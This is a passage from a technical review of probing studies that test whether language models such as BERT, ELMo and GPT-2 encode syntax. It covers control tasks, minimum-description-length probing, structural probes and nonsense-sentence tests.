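I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first step holds because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone. The second step holds because undoing BERT's computation cannot add information either. Undoing it recovers the original sentence, so the chain starts and ends with the same quantity, and everything in between must equal it. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the plain text does.

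The proof assumes that no two words in context get the same vector, so that the sentence is recoverable in principle. Setting aside rounding, this is a mild assumption, because even vectors drawn at random would almost certainly all differ. For the same reason, a network with random weights would normally count as encoding just as much syntax as a trained one.

If "BERT encodes syntax" is a claim about the amount of information in BERT's vectors, it is true but almost trivial. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the vectors.

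Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. To see how much the context adds, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. They call replacing BERT's vectors in this way a control function. It keeps the real labels, whereas a control task changes the labels instead of the vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best.

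For English tags, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. For the names of dependency relations, which depend more on context, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages tested. The largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, about 12% of the total uncertainty.

For tags, though, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, and the probe on fastText left 0.23. A perfect probe on BERT would do at least as well as one on fastText, because BERT's vector determines which word it belongs to, and the word determines the fastText vector. The real probes couldn't learn this mapping from a finite treebank, so even the best of 50 probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

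### Ease of extraction

The main reply to the argument is that a language model cannot add information to a sentence but can make the information easier to extract, which is what many researchers already meant by "encodes". Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and urge future work to pursue it. They doubt that the number of layers in a probe is a good measure of ease, since a probe with one hidden layer can approximate any function if it has enough hidden units.

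The most accurate probe can be the wrong choice, as Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, a study of models that forecast numerical series. They trained probes to classify properties such as the volatility of a 16-point segment. At the model's input layer, linear probes scored between 27.7% and 54.9% on three such properties, where guessing gives 25%. The first layer of processing raised their average accuracy by 26.7 points. A multilayer probe was already close to its maximum accuracy at the input layer, so it could not have shown the first layer's effect. The model's own final step also reads its vectors linearly, which gives Kim and Kim a principled reason to prefer linear probes, but language models don't offer such a clear guide for syntax.

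The choice between control tasks and control functions matters less than the choice of goal. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two are equivalent for choosing a probe, as long as the control is random. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) ranks probes by the amount of information they find, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, but acknowledges that this doesn't match its own goal of finding which parts of a vector hold the information.

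### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, quantified ease of extraction. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for a set of words, but only the sender has the tags. The sender wants to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a tag takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that tag. A tag with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a tag with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15.

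The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so an honest count has to include the cost of learning. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the procedure is as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of tags without any probe. With K possible tags, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to transmit the next, larger block.
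4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the tags have arrived.

The code length is the total number of bits:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ *p*(each later tag, under the latest probe)

where t₁ is the size of the first block. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data. The later blocks brought the total to 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 100%.

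Here is an invented example with 16 words and four possible tags. For simplicity, the probe gives the correct tag the same probability throughout a block.

| Words sent | Words used to train the probe | Real tags: probability of correct tag | Bits | Control tags: probability of correct tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
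| 5–8 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | | 24.0 |

Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits. The real tags compress well because the probe picks up a pattern after a few words, while the control tags still need many bits each until words start to repeat. A probe trained on all 16 words might be equally accurate on both sets, and then accuracy would not show the difference.

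### Code lengths for real and control tags

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths are in kilobits for about 950,000 tags, which would take roughly 5,100 kilobits to send without a probe.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
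| Starting vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the starting vectors, the probe is more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, but encoding the real tags takes just over half as many bits. On the first context layer, the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points, but the control tags take over five times as many bits as the real ones.

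The first context layer gives a shorter code for real tags than the second. This agrees with the later results in *Conditional probing* but not with selectivity, which was higher for the second layer. Accuracy could not be used to rank the two layers, because the order changed with the probe's random starting weights.

Voita and Titov also tried a second method, the variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It removes units from the probe that don't save more bits than they add. Each hidden layer started with 1,000 units, of which between 33 and 75 were left for real tags and between 137 and 481 for control tags. The code lengths were close to those of the online code. The size of probe that a task needs and the number of examples it needs therefore led to much the same conclusion, which makes it more plausible that both reflect a real property of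 the vectors.

They call code length stable because it led to the same conclusion with ten different probes. On the starting vectors, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on control tags than on real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The stability is mostly in the code length for real tags, which stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits. The code length for control tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, so the ratio between the two still depends a good deal on the choice of probe.

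Code length is less decisive about untrained networks. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the starting vectors had random weights. Sending the names of dependency relations took 175 kilobits with the starting vectors, 106 with the random network's first layer and 74 with the trained network's first layer. They emphasise that training at least doubles the improvement in compression ratio that comes from context. But the random network still saves 69 kilobits, about two-thirds of the 101 that the trained network saves, just by mixing in neighbouring words. A short code therefore shows that labels are easy to learn from the vectors, but not whether the probe learned them from syntax or from simple contextual cues.

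None of these probes was linear, so the experiments leave open how many bits a linear probe would need.

### Removing memorisable words from the test

A more direct way to deal with memorisation is to test the probe on items it cannot have memorised. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe classifies a word, a phrase or a pair of them from their vectors alone, in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. Many test items also occurred in the training data, including 97.1% of those for Penn Treebank tags and 62.2% of those for the names of its dependency relations.

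They describe these as items that have only one label in training and can therefore be looked up. That description can't be quite right for tags, because giving each word its most frequent tag is only about 90% accurate. The 97.1% matches the share of test words that occur in the training data at all, so the filter probably removed every word seen in training.

They removed these items and compared BERT with an untrained copy. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on the remaining items.

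| Task | BERT | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, Penn Treebank | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Tags, English Web Treebank | 79.7% | 25.9% |
| Relation names, Penn Treebank | 78.6% | 33.6% |
| Relation names, English Web Treebank | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| Whether two words are linked, Penn Treebank | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether two words are linked, English Web Treebank | 66.5% | 62.7% |

On the full set of Penn Treebank tags, the accuracies had been about 97% and 66%, so removing familiar words nearly doubled the gap. This is strong evidence that the probe's success with the trained model doesn't come only from memorised words. Other cues remain after the filtering, however, so it is not yet evidence of syntax. One of BERT's word pieces may be an ending such as "-ing", which is informative even in a new word. The remaining words are also unrepresentative of the language, since they include hardly any determiners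 or prepositions.

Attachment is the most clearly syntactic of the three tasks, but BERT's poor results on it in the last two rows are probably due to the probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors before passing them to the probe. A linear probe's score for an average is the average of its scores for the two words, so it can't represent whether the words fit together. A high score for "dog" raises the score of every pair containing "dog". Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe does not have this limitation. A probe with a hidden layer can also partly overcome it, and on the Penn Treebank it reached 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with the untrained copy.

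Ray Choudhury and Kalra suggest that their results make description-length probing unnecessary for large datasets. In a standard approximation, the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe depends only on its number of weights and the number of examples. Probes trained on two sets of vectors would then need the same number of bits and differ only in fit. This seems to conflict with Voita and Titov's measurements, in which describing the probe took several times as many bits for control tags as for real ones with the same number of examples. Those probes were multilayer, though, and the argument may hold better for linear ones.

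Researchers can also keep training and test words separate from the start, rather than filtering the test set afterwards. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how language models count letters, such as the p's in "apple". They trained linear probes to read the count from the vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and tested them only on words that were not in the training set. They argue that control tasks do not apply in this setting. A random label memorised for "apple" does not help with "distribution", so the control probe would score at chance and selectivity would add no information.

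They are right that a probe could not have memorised the words in their whole-word tests, because those words were new, but they go too far when they call memorisation "structurally impossible". The pieces that make up the words could recur, so a probe might learn how many p's come with a particular piece and apply this to a new word containing it.

Testing on new words also suits letter counts better than grammar. Different words use much the same letters, so a test on new words leaves nothing out. Grammar depends heavily on a small set of words such as "the", "of" and "that", and a test without them would leave out much of English syntax.

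### Selectivity in 2026

Control tasks are still used and can still catch errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for information about the answers to simple tasks inside six language models. When the task was to name an object's colour, multilayer probes placed the correct answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected six such results as false positives after using a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang.

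The probes had relied on how often each answer occurs. Few colours are common, so the ten most frequent will usually include the right answer whatever the object is. A control task can reveal this shortcut only if its random labels have similar frequencies to the real ones. Hewitt and Liang had considered the exact distribution unimportant for tagging, but it matters a great deal for colours.

The absolute level of selectivity, including its sign, can be harder to interpret than its change during training. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. For a word's distance from its head and its depth in the tree, selectivity was negative at every point but rose steadily. Scores on the control tasks hardly changed, so the rise came from better scores on the real labels.

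The control also made little difference to the answer to their main question, whether certain changes in the geometry of training come before the sharpest rise in a probe's score. When they used plain scores instead of selectivity, the order of events changed for only one of the twelve properties in each model.

Wang and colleagues also ran into the problem Datta and colleagues describe. Some of their probes predicted statistics of short word sequences and were tested only on sequences that had not occurred in training. They scored these probes with R², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The control probes did worse than predicting the average, so their scores were negative. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, so it came out higher than the real score and credited the language model for the control probes' failure.

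One task had a baseline that is easier to interpret. A probe on Pythia had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, in sentences with distracting nouns before the verb. A lookup table that used only the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate, and the probe reached about 93%. The lookup table's accuracy shows how much memorising words helps with the real labels, which a control task cannot measure.

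Some newer probes predict properties that don't belong to words, and for these a word-based control tests the wrong shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the reasoning a model writes before answering. They inserted the vector from each step into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from the vector whether the answer would be correct. On new questions, the probe ranked a successful vector above an unsuccessful one 84% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B, where chance is 50%.

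The same word can have a successful vector in one place and an unsuccessful one in another, so memorising words would not help the probe much. Position is a more plausible shortcut, because the model may already have computed the answer by the later stages of the reasoning. A suitable control would give each position a fixed random label, which the probe could learn only by reading the position from the vector.

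A control is much weaker if every example gets its own random label. Suppose each occurrence of "dog" receives one of four labels at random. A probe may memorise all the labels in the training data, but they don't help it predict the new labels in the test data, so no probe of any size can expect to beat 25% there. In Hewitt and Liang's version, "dog" keeps the same label throughout, so memorisation can show up in the test score.

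Kim and Kim included a random-label control for their forecasting models, and the probe never scored above 26.4%, where chance was 25%. They call it a "pipeline sanity check", which is a fair description because a score well above chance would have revealed an error such as test labels leaking into the training data. But a score at chance does not show that a probe cannot memorise, and selectivity measured against such a control is accuracy minus 25 points.

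## Parse trees from BERT, tested on nonsense sentences

The best-known evidence for syntax in BERT comes from a probe that predicts distances between words instead of labelling them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a linear map to place words close together when they are close in the sentence's parse tree. The trees they recovered from BERT's vectors contained up to 82.5% of the correct links. Control tasks expose probes that memorise a label for each word, but memorising would help little here because the distance between two words changes from sentence to sentence. The map could still rely on what the words mean or on which words are nearby, and later experiments tested both possibilities.

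### From vectors to a tree

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 blog post on the same work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence. Anyone who knows all the distances in a sentence can reconstruct the tree by linking every pair of words at distance one.

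The probe is a single matrix, B. For two words with embeddings *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, it predicts the distance

D(i, j) = (B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

In other words, it subtracts one embedding from the other, multiplies the result by B, then squares each number and adds them up. Training adjusts B to minimise

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |T(i, j) − D(i, j)|

where T(i, j) is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating, since a sentence of n words has n² pairs.

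This probe is linear in that B is a linear map, but unlike a logistic regression, it doesn't score tags or use a softmax to produce probabilities. At full size, B has over a million adjustable numbers for BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models. But Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stops improving once B maps each embedding to 64 or 128 numbers. With 64, B has 65,536 adjustable numbers, not many more than a logistic regression that predicts tags from ELMo.

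D is a squared distance, which Hewitt and Manning chose because it worked better in practice. Geometry suggests why squaring helps. In "The old dog slept", the words "The", "old" and "slept" are all linked to "dog". If B places "dog" at (0, 0, 0) and the other three at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance between any two words equals the number of steps between them in the tree. Ordinary distances could not match this tree in any number of dimensions, because "dog" would have to lie halfway between "The" and "old" and also between "The" and "slept", which would put "old" and "slept" in the same place.

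A real probe only approximates these distances. Suppose it predicts the following:

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| old – dog | 1 | 0.8 |
| The – dog | 1 | 1.2 |
| dog – slept | 1 | 1.4 |
| The – old | 2 | 1.6 |
| old – slept | 2 | 2.1 |
| The – slept | 2 | 2.5 |

The errors add up to 1.8. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 4², which gives 0.225.

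No predicted distance is exactly 1, so the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The researcher can find it by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. Here, this method links "old" to "dog", then "The" to "dog", then "dog" to "slept", which connects all four words and gives the correct tree.

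A small error in a predicted distance can change the tree. If the distance between "The" and "old" were 1.1 instead of 1.6, that link would come second, and the link from "The" to "dog" would close a loop. The tree would then link each word to the next and have two of the three correct links, for a UUAS of 67%.

Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to recover the direction of the links. They fitted the squared length of B*h* to a word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root. The deeper word in a link is the dependent. Using BERT-large, this probe correctly identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

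### What Hewitt and Manning found

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, converted to Stanford dependencies. The correlation in the table measures how well the order of the predicted distances matches the order of the true ones, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Source of the tree | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
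| ELMo, starting vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of starting vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Random LSTM on starting vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The weighted average blends each word's starting vector with those of the other words, and the weight halves with each word of distance. The random LSTM is the same kind of partly untrained network that Hewitt and Liang used. Since it has the same starting vectors as ELMo, the 17-point gap between them must come from ELMo's training. Hewitt and Manning did not include an untrained BERT, so the BERT results have no equally close comparison.

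They conclude that the probe cannot simply learn to parse from any informative vectors, because it does poorly on the baselines. They also stress that their hypothesis is strict. A deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same vectors, but the structural probe succeeds only if one map, applied to every sentence, gives roughly the right distance between every pair of words.

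They also claim that distances have the advantage of avoiding some arbitrary decisions about which word is the head. This is only partly true, since UD and the Stanford scheme differ in some distances as well as some directions.

The blog post addresses whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe", which is a narrower question than whether the model learned it. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that other researchers often cite such results as if they settled the broader question.

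### Sentences with invented words

In ordinary text, meaning is a good guide to syntax. A probe could link "dog" to "barked" because dogs bark, without any information about subjects and verbs. To remove this cue, Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on nonsense sentences, which they call Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem.

They started with a database of plausible one-syllable English non-words and added regular endings by hand-written rules, producing 1,361 invented word types. They then took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a UD treebank, and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form wherever they had one. For example, a plural noun became an invented plural. Words such as "the" and "of" stayed in place, and the correct tree did not change. The probes had been trained only on normal sentences.

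Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2 with two probes. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation. The perceptron probe computes distances with the same formula but is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree, so they scored it by UUAS.

With the perceptron probe, the three models' UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with information about each word's position.

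The structural probe did worse relative to its baselines. One baseline ignores the words and, for each sentence length, returns a tree built from the links most common in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

These percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The baseline has the same score on both sets of sentences, so BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041. It is more worrying that BERT's lead was so small to begin with. There are few possible unlabelled trees without arrows (only 16 for four words and 125 for five), and some shapes are much more common than others, so a baseline that uses no information about the words can do quite well.

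Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they decline to say what this implies about the models. The probes had never trained on nonsense sentences, so this reliance may come from the probes rather than the models. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough invented words to do this.

Maudslay and Cotterell may also have lowered the scores by using only the vector of the first piece when a model split a word. Models are likely to split invented words more often than familiar ones, and the grammatical ending may then fall in a later piece. This would especially hurt GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. If it split an invented plural "glorps" into "gl" and "orps", the vector for "gl" could not reflect the ending. That might explain some of GPT-2's poor result, although nobody has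 tested it.

Replacing a real word with an invented one also removes grammatical information. The verb "put", for example, nearly always takes an object and a place, which a model can only learn from seeing "put". An invented verb lacks this information, so part of the drop may reflect lost grammar.

### Nonsense made from real words

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) avoided several of these problems by making nonsense sentences from existing words. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with words that occur elsewhere with the same tag, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. The procedure swaps single words, although the paper's abstract describes it as swapping constituents. One of the more heavily altered sentences contains the words "succeed either board as a cash-rich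 director".

Arps and colleagues also probed a different kind of structure, the constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases. For example, "a mat" is a noun phrase inside the prepositional phrase "on a mat". They trained three linear classifiers on the vectors of adjacent words. The first predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words. The second predicts how deep that phrase is compared with the one for the previous pair. The third identifies single-word phrases. Together, these predictions determine the whole tree.

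The table gives results for RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds. The last column is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| Training text | Test text | F1, RoBERTa | Lead over untrained BERT | F1, untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.6 | 31.2 | 51.4 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 77.8 | 31.7 | 46.1 |
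| Two thirds replaced | Original | 78.3 | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 28.1 | 44.7 |

When two thirds of the words were replaced, RoBERTa's score fell by almost ten points. But the untrained network's score fell by nearly seven, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31.2 points to 28.1. If the lead had come mainly from information about which words make sense together, it should have shrunk much more. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained network is a BERT, not a RoBERTa, but this matters more for the size of the lead than for how much it shrank.

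In the third row, a probe trained mostly on nonsense still did well on ordinary sentences, which suggests that it learned something that does not depend on meaning. Arps and colleagues also ranked the individual numbers in the vectors by their importance to a related task. Probes trained on nonsense relied on largely different numbers from probes trained on the original text.

Arps and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the Jabberwocky results to the choice of words. RoBERTa had seen the replacement words during its own training and could have learned how they behave grammatically. Some of the remaining loss may come from sentences that are ungrammatical as well as meaningless. For example, one altered sentence contains "ca succeed", because the treebank splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't".

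The experiment is strong evidence against meaning as the main explanation, but it leaves other cues in place. The replacement words keep their usual grammatical roles, so the same sequence of word classes is still available to the probe.

### A record of neighbouring words

A sequence of word classes may be enough to guess many trees. This again raises Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, that a probe relies only on the neighbouring words recorded in each vector.

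This could happen with the structural probe. Suppose the vector for "the" contains a trace of the next word, "dog". B could map that trace to the same place as the vector for "dog". The two words would then be close together, and the spanning tree would link them, even though the vectors recorded only which word came next.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can rule this out:

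| Baseline | Why beating it does not refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A random vector for each word | It contains nothing about the neighbours |
| Random labels, as in a control task | The labels depend only on the word, so neighbours are no help |
| The model's starting vectors | They contain almost nothing about the neighbours |
| An untrained network | It does mix in neighbours, but a trained network may store them in a more useful form |

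Hewitt and Manning's baselines fall into the last two groups. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that restricting the probe does not help either, because nobody has proved that a given probe is too weak to learn the task from neighbouring words.

They also offer a different explanation for why probes find syntax mainly in BERT's middle layers. Their nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, recovered the next word best from layer 3 of BERT-base. They recovered words two positions away best from layer 6 (24.2% of the time) and words three positions away best from layer 5 (14.7%). Parsing depends on more distant words than tagging does, so a probe for trees should do best in those layers even if those layers encode only the surrounding words. The structural probe's best layer in BERT-base was layer 7, close to both.

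The simplest form of the hypothesis, in which the vectors record only adjacent words, cannot explain Hewitt and Manning's scores. Linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of 48.9%, so about half of the correct links join adjacent words. Even if the probe on BERT-large found all of those, it would also need about two thirds of the longer links to reach its UUAS of 82.5%. A record of more distant words might help it find some of these links, but the exact identity of distant words is much harder to recover from the vectors. If the probe depends on such a record, its accuracy should fall quickly as words get further apart.

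### Distance, depth and predictability

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that accuracy does fall with distance in three models, two of them much larger than BERT. They trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank. They also trained polar probes, which extend structural probes by using angles to encode the type and direction of each link. They then tested how three properties of a link affected the chance that the probe would find it.

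Word distance had a large effect on accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues isolated this effect by putting adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

**Syntactic depth** also mattered. In natural sentences, when the head was ten steps from the root, the probes were hardly better than distances computed from the model's vectors without any training. The distance between words seems to matter more than depth. In sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on the innermost subject and verb, which are the deepest but also the closest together.

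Predictability, measured as surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word after the words before it), made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deeply nested links. This inference fits the results of Arps and colleagues better than it fits the Jabberwocky results. The surprisal finding can be reconciled with the Jabberwocky results, because the model has seen even the surprising words of natural text before, but not invented words.

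Short sentences can mislead the probes too. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb belongs with "keys" but stands next to "cabinet". In sentences like this, the polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The problem was somewhat milder with BERT, which can use the context on both sides of a word. The blog post on the original probe showed four sentences in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite intervening nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested 80,000 constructed sentences, so their less favorable result deserves more weight.

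Yet the same experiment contains evidence that the probe uses more than proximity. The probe made more mistakes when the nearby noun had the same number as the subject, so that the verb form fitted both, than when only the subject matched the verb. The words were in the same positions in both cases, so grammatical number must have influenced the distances.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* refines these results by scoring each of 42 grammatical relations separately. Relations with fixed wording, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, had the highest scores. Links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", had the lowest. Frequency does not explain the difference, because the two relations are about equally common.

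In BERT-base, three quantities together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in the share of links recovered. Two were the average and spread of the distance between the linked words, both on a logarithmic scale. The third was the diversity of the words that serve as heads, measured so that words with similar vectors count as near-duplicates. With distance held constant, each extra bit of diversity went with a drop of about eight percentage points in the share recovered. The pattern was similar in four other models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

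The paper reasonably interprets this as a limit on abstraction. If a model encoded "subject of" as one abstract relation, the verb a subject belongs to should make little difference. But a single linear map has to handle every relation at once, and it may fit varied vectors less well.

The paper also suggests that relations with fixed wording may depend on detecting short word sequences, because results for several of them were worse in a RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The context-only hypothesis may well be right for those relations.

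Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible reasons for the effect of distance. Most links in the training data are between adjacent words, so the probe may become biased towards them. The models may also encode syntax in a non-linear form that a linear probe can't capture, or may represent long links poorly. The effect is therefore consistent with the probes picking up a record of neighbouring words, but these other explanations could also account for it. The probes were still far more accurate than a baseline that used only distance.

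### Structure that the training trees leave out

Another approach is to ask whether the probe responds to structure that its training trees do not contain. In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy (2025) applied Hewitt and Manning's trained probe for BERT-large to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
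- What did she think he ate?

In a dependency tree, "what" is one step from "eat" or "ate" in all three questions. In Minimalism, which uses constituency trees, the embedded clause gets larger from one question to the next, and the two words are roughly 11, 13 and 15 steps apart. A probe that reproduced only dependency distances should predict the same distance for all three questions.

Kennedy generated 18,252 such questions, including some with a further embedded clause, and varied the number of words between "what" and the verb. The probe linked the two words correctly in 4,034 questions (22%), and Kennedy analysed only those. The share is low partly because the training text came from newspapers, which contain few questions of this kind.

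The predicted distances did depend on the type of clause. The clearest difference was that finite clauses, such as "he ate", had longer distances than the other two types. Kennedy argues that the probe's training cannot have produced this difference, because the training trees do not encode clause size.

The evidence for the full Minimalist ordering is weaker. Kennedy reports that clauses with "to" have longer distances than those without it, but in the paper's regression this holds only when "what" and the verb are more than about seven words apart. When they are closer, the order is reversed. Kennedy also acknowledges that the probe may be responding to whether the verb is finite rather than to the clause's size. Finite clauses also differ on the surface, with "he" in place of "him" and "ate" in place of "eat".

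*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* followed up on this with 13 newer models from four families. It measured the predicted distance between the embedded subject and its verb, which are always one step apart in Universal Dependencies. In all 13 models, the distance was shortest for "he ate", longer for "him eat" and longest for "him to eat". Word distance can't explain the difference between "he ate" and "him eat", because the subject and verb are adjacent in both. The choice of main verb doesn't explain the difference between "he ate" and "him to eat", which remained when "expect" introduced both.

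To control for the remaining differences in word form, the researchers kept the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example giving "expect" the vector of "think". In 8 of the 13 models, the distances moved in the directions the researchers' Minimalist account predicts, whichever verb's vector they replaced. The words were the same before and after, so in those models the shift must come from information about the main verb that reached the later vectors. That information could be about the type of clause the verb introduces without taking the specific form that Minimalism proposes.

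### Which cues remain

Word identity and word order are not enough to explain the structural probe's success. ELMo's starting vectors gave a UUAS of 26.8% and linking adjacent words gave 48.9%, both far below the trained models' scores. Predictability has little effect on the probes' accuracy. The Jabberwocky results suggest that meaning contributes something, but the tests with real words make it very unlikely that meaning is the main source of that accuracy.

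None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the probes rely on a compressed record of nearby words and their grammatical classes. Both kinds of nonsense sentence preserve word order and most of the clues to word class, and the probes' accuracy falls with distance much as it would if they relied on such a record. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that changing the main verb's vector can alter the probe's estimate of the distance between two other words, even though the sentence stays the same. A record of word classes alone would not explain this, since "expect" and "think" are both verbs, but a record of the particular verb and the clauses that usually follow it might.

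## Michael et al. (2020): withholding the labels from the probe

The probes in the earlier experiments all trained on the grammatical structure they were supposed to find. The structural probe, for example, trained on distances from treebank trees, so it may have learned part of the treebank's scheme instead of finding it in BERT's vectors. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) withheld most of this information. They trained a probe only on whether two words were linked in the dependency tree, and it sorted the links into classes of its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, its classes for BERT-large scored 0.19 for agreement with the relation names in Universal Dependencies, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on those names.

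### Why a supervised probe can find too much

Universal Dependencies names every link between words. In "The dog slept", "dog" is the subject of "slept" and "The" is the determiner of "dog". *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a probe could name such relations from the vectors of two linked words. The probe scored 95.4 out of 100 on F1 with BERT-large, and still scored 80.2 with BERT-large's context-free starting vectors.

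Given two linked words, a supervised probe can therefore identify most relations from the words alone. This illustrates Michael and colleagues' broader worry that supervised probes fit weak features, which are slight regularities in the vectors that individually carry little information and may have no important place in how the model organises language. A probe with enough labelled examples can find many of them and add them together. Ray Choudhury and Kalra count about 204,000 labelled links in the training part of the English Web Treebank, which is ample for this.

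One way to avoid the labels is to cluster the vectors, grouping those that lie close together. But the clusters tend to follow whatever varies most in the vectors, which in earlier studies was usually the identity or sense of the word. As a compromise between using labels and clustering, Michael and colleagues use a yes-or-no question to direct the probe towards syntax without giving it any categories. They call this method latent subclass learning (LSL).

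### One answer from several scores

Ordinary logistic regression answers a yes-or-no question with a single score. If *x* is the input vector and *w* is a list of learned weights, then

P(yes) = σ(*w*·*x*)

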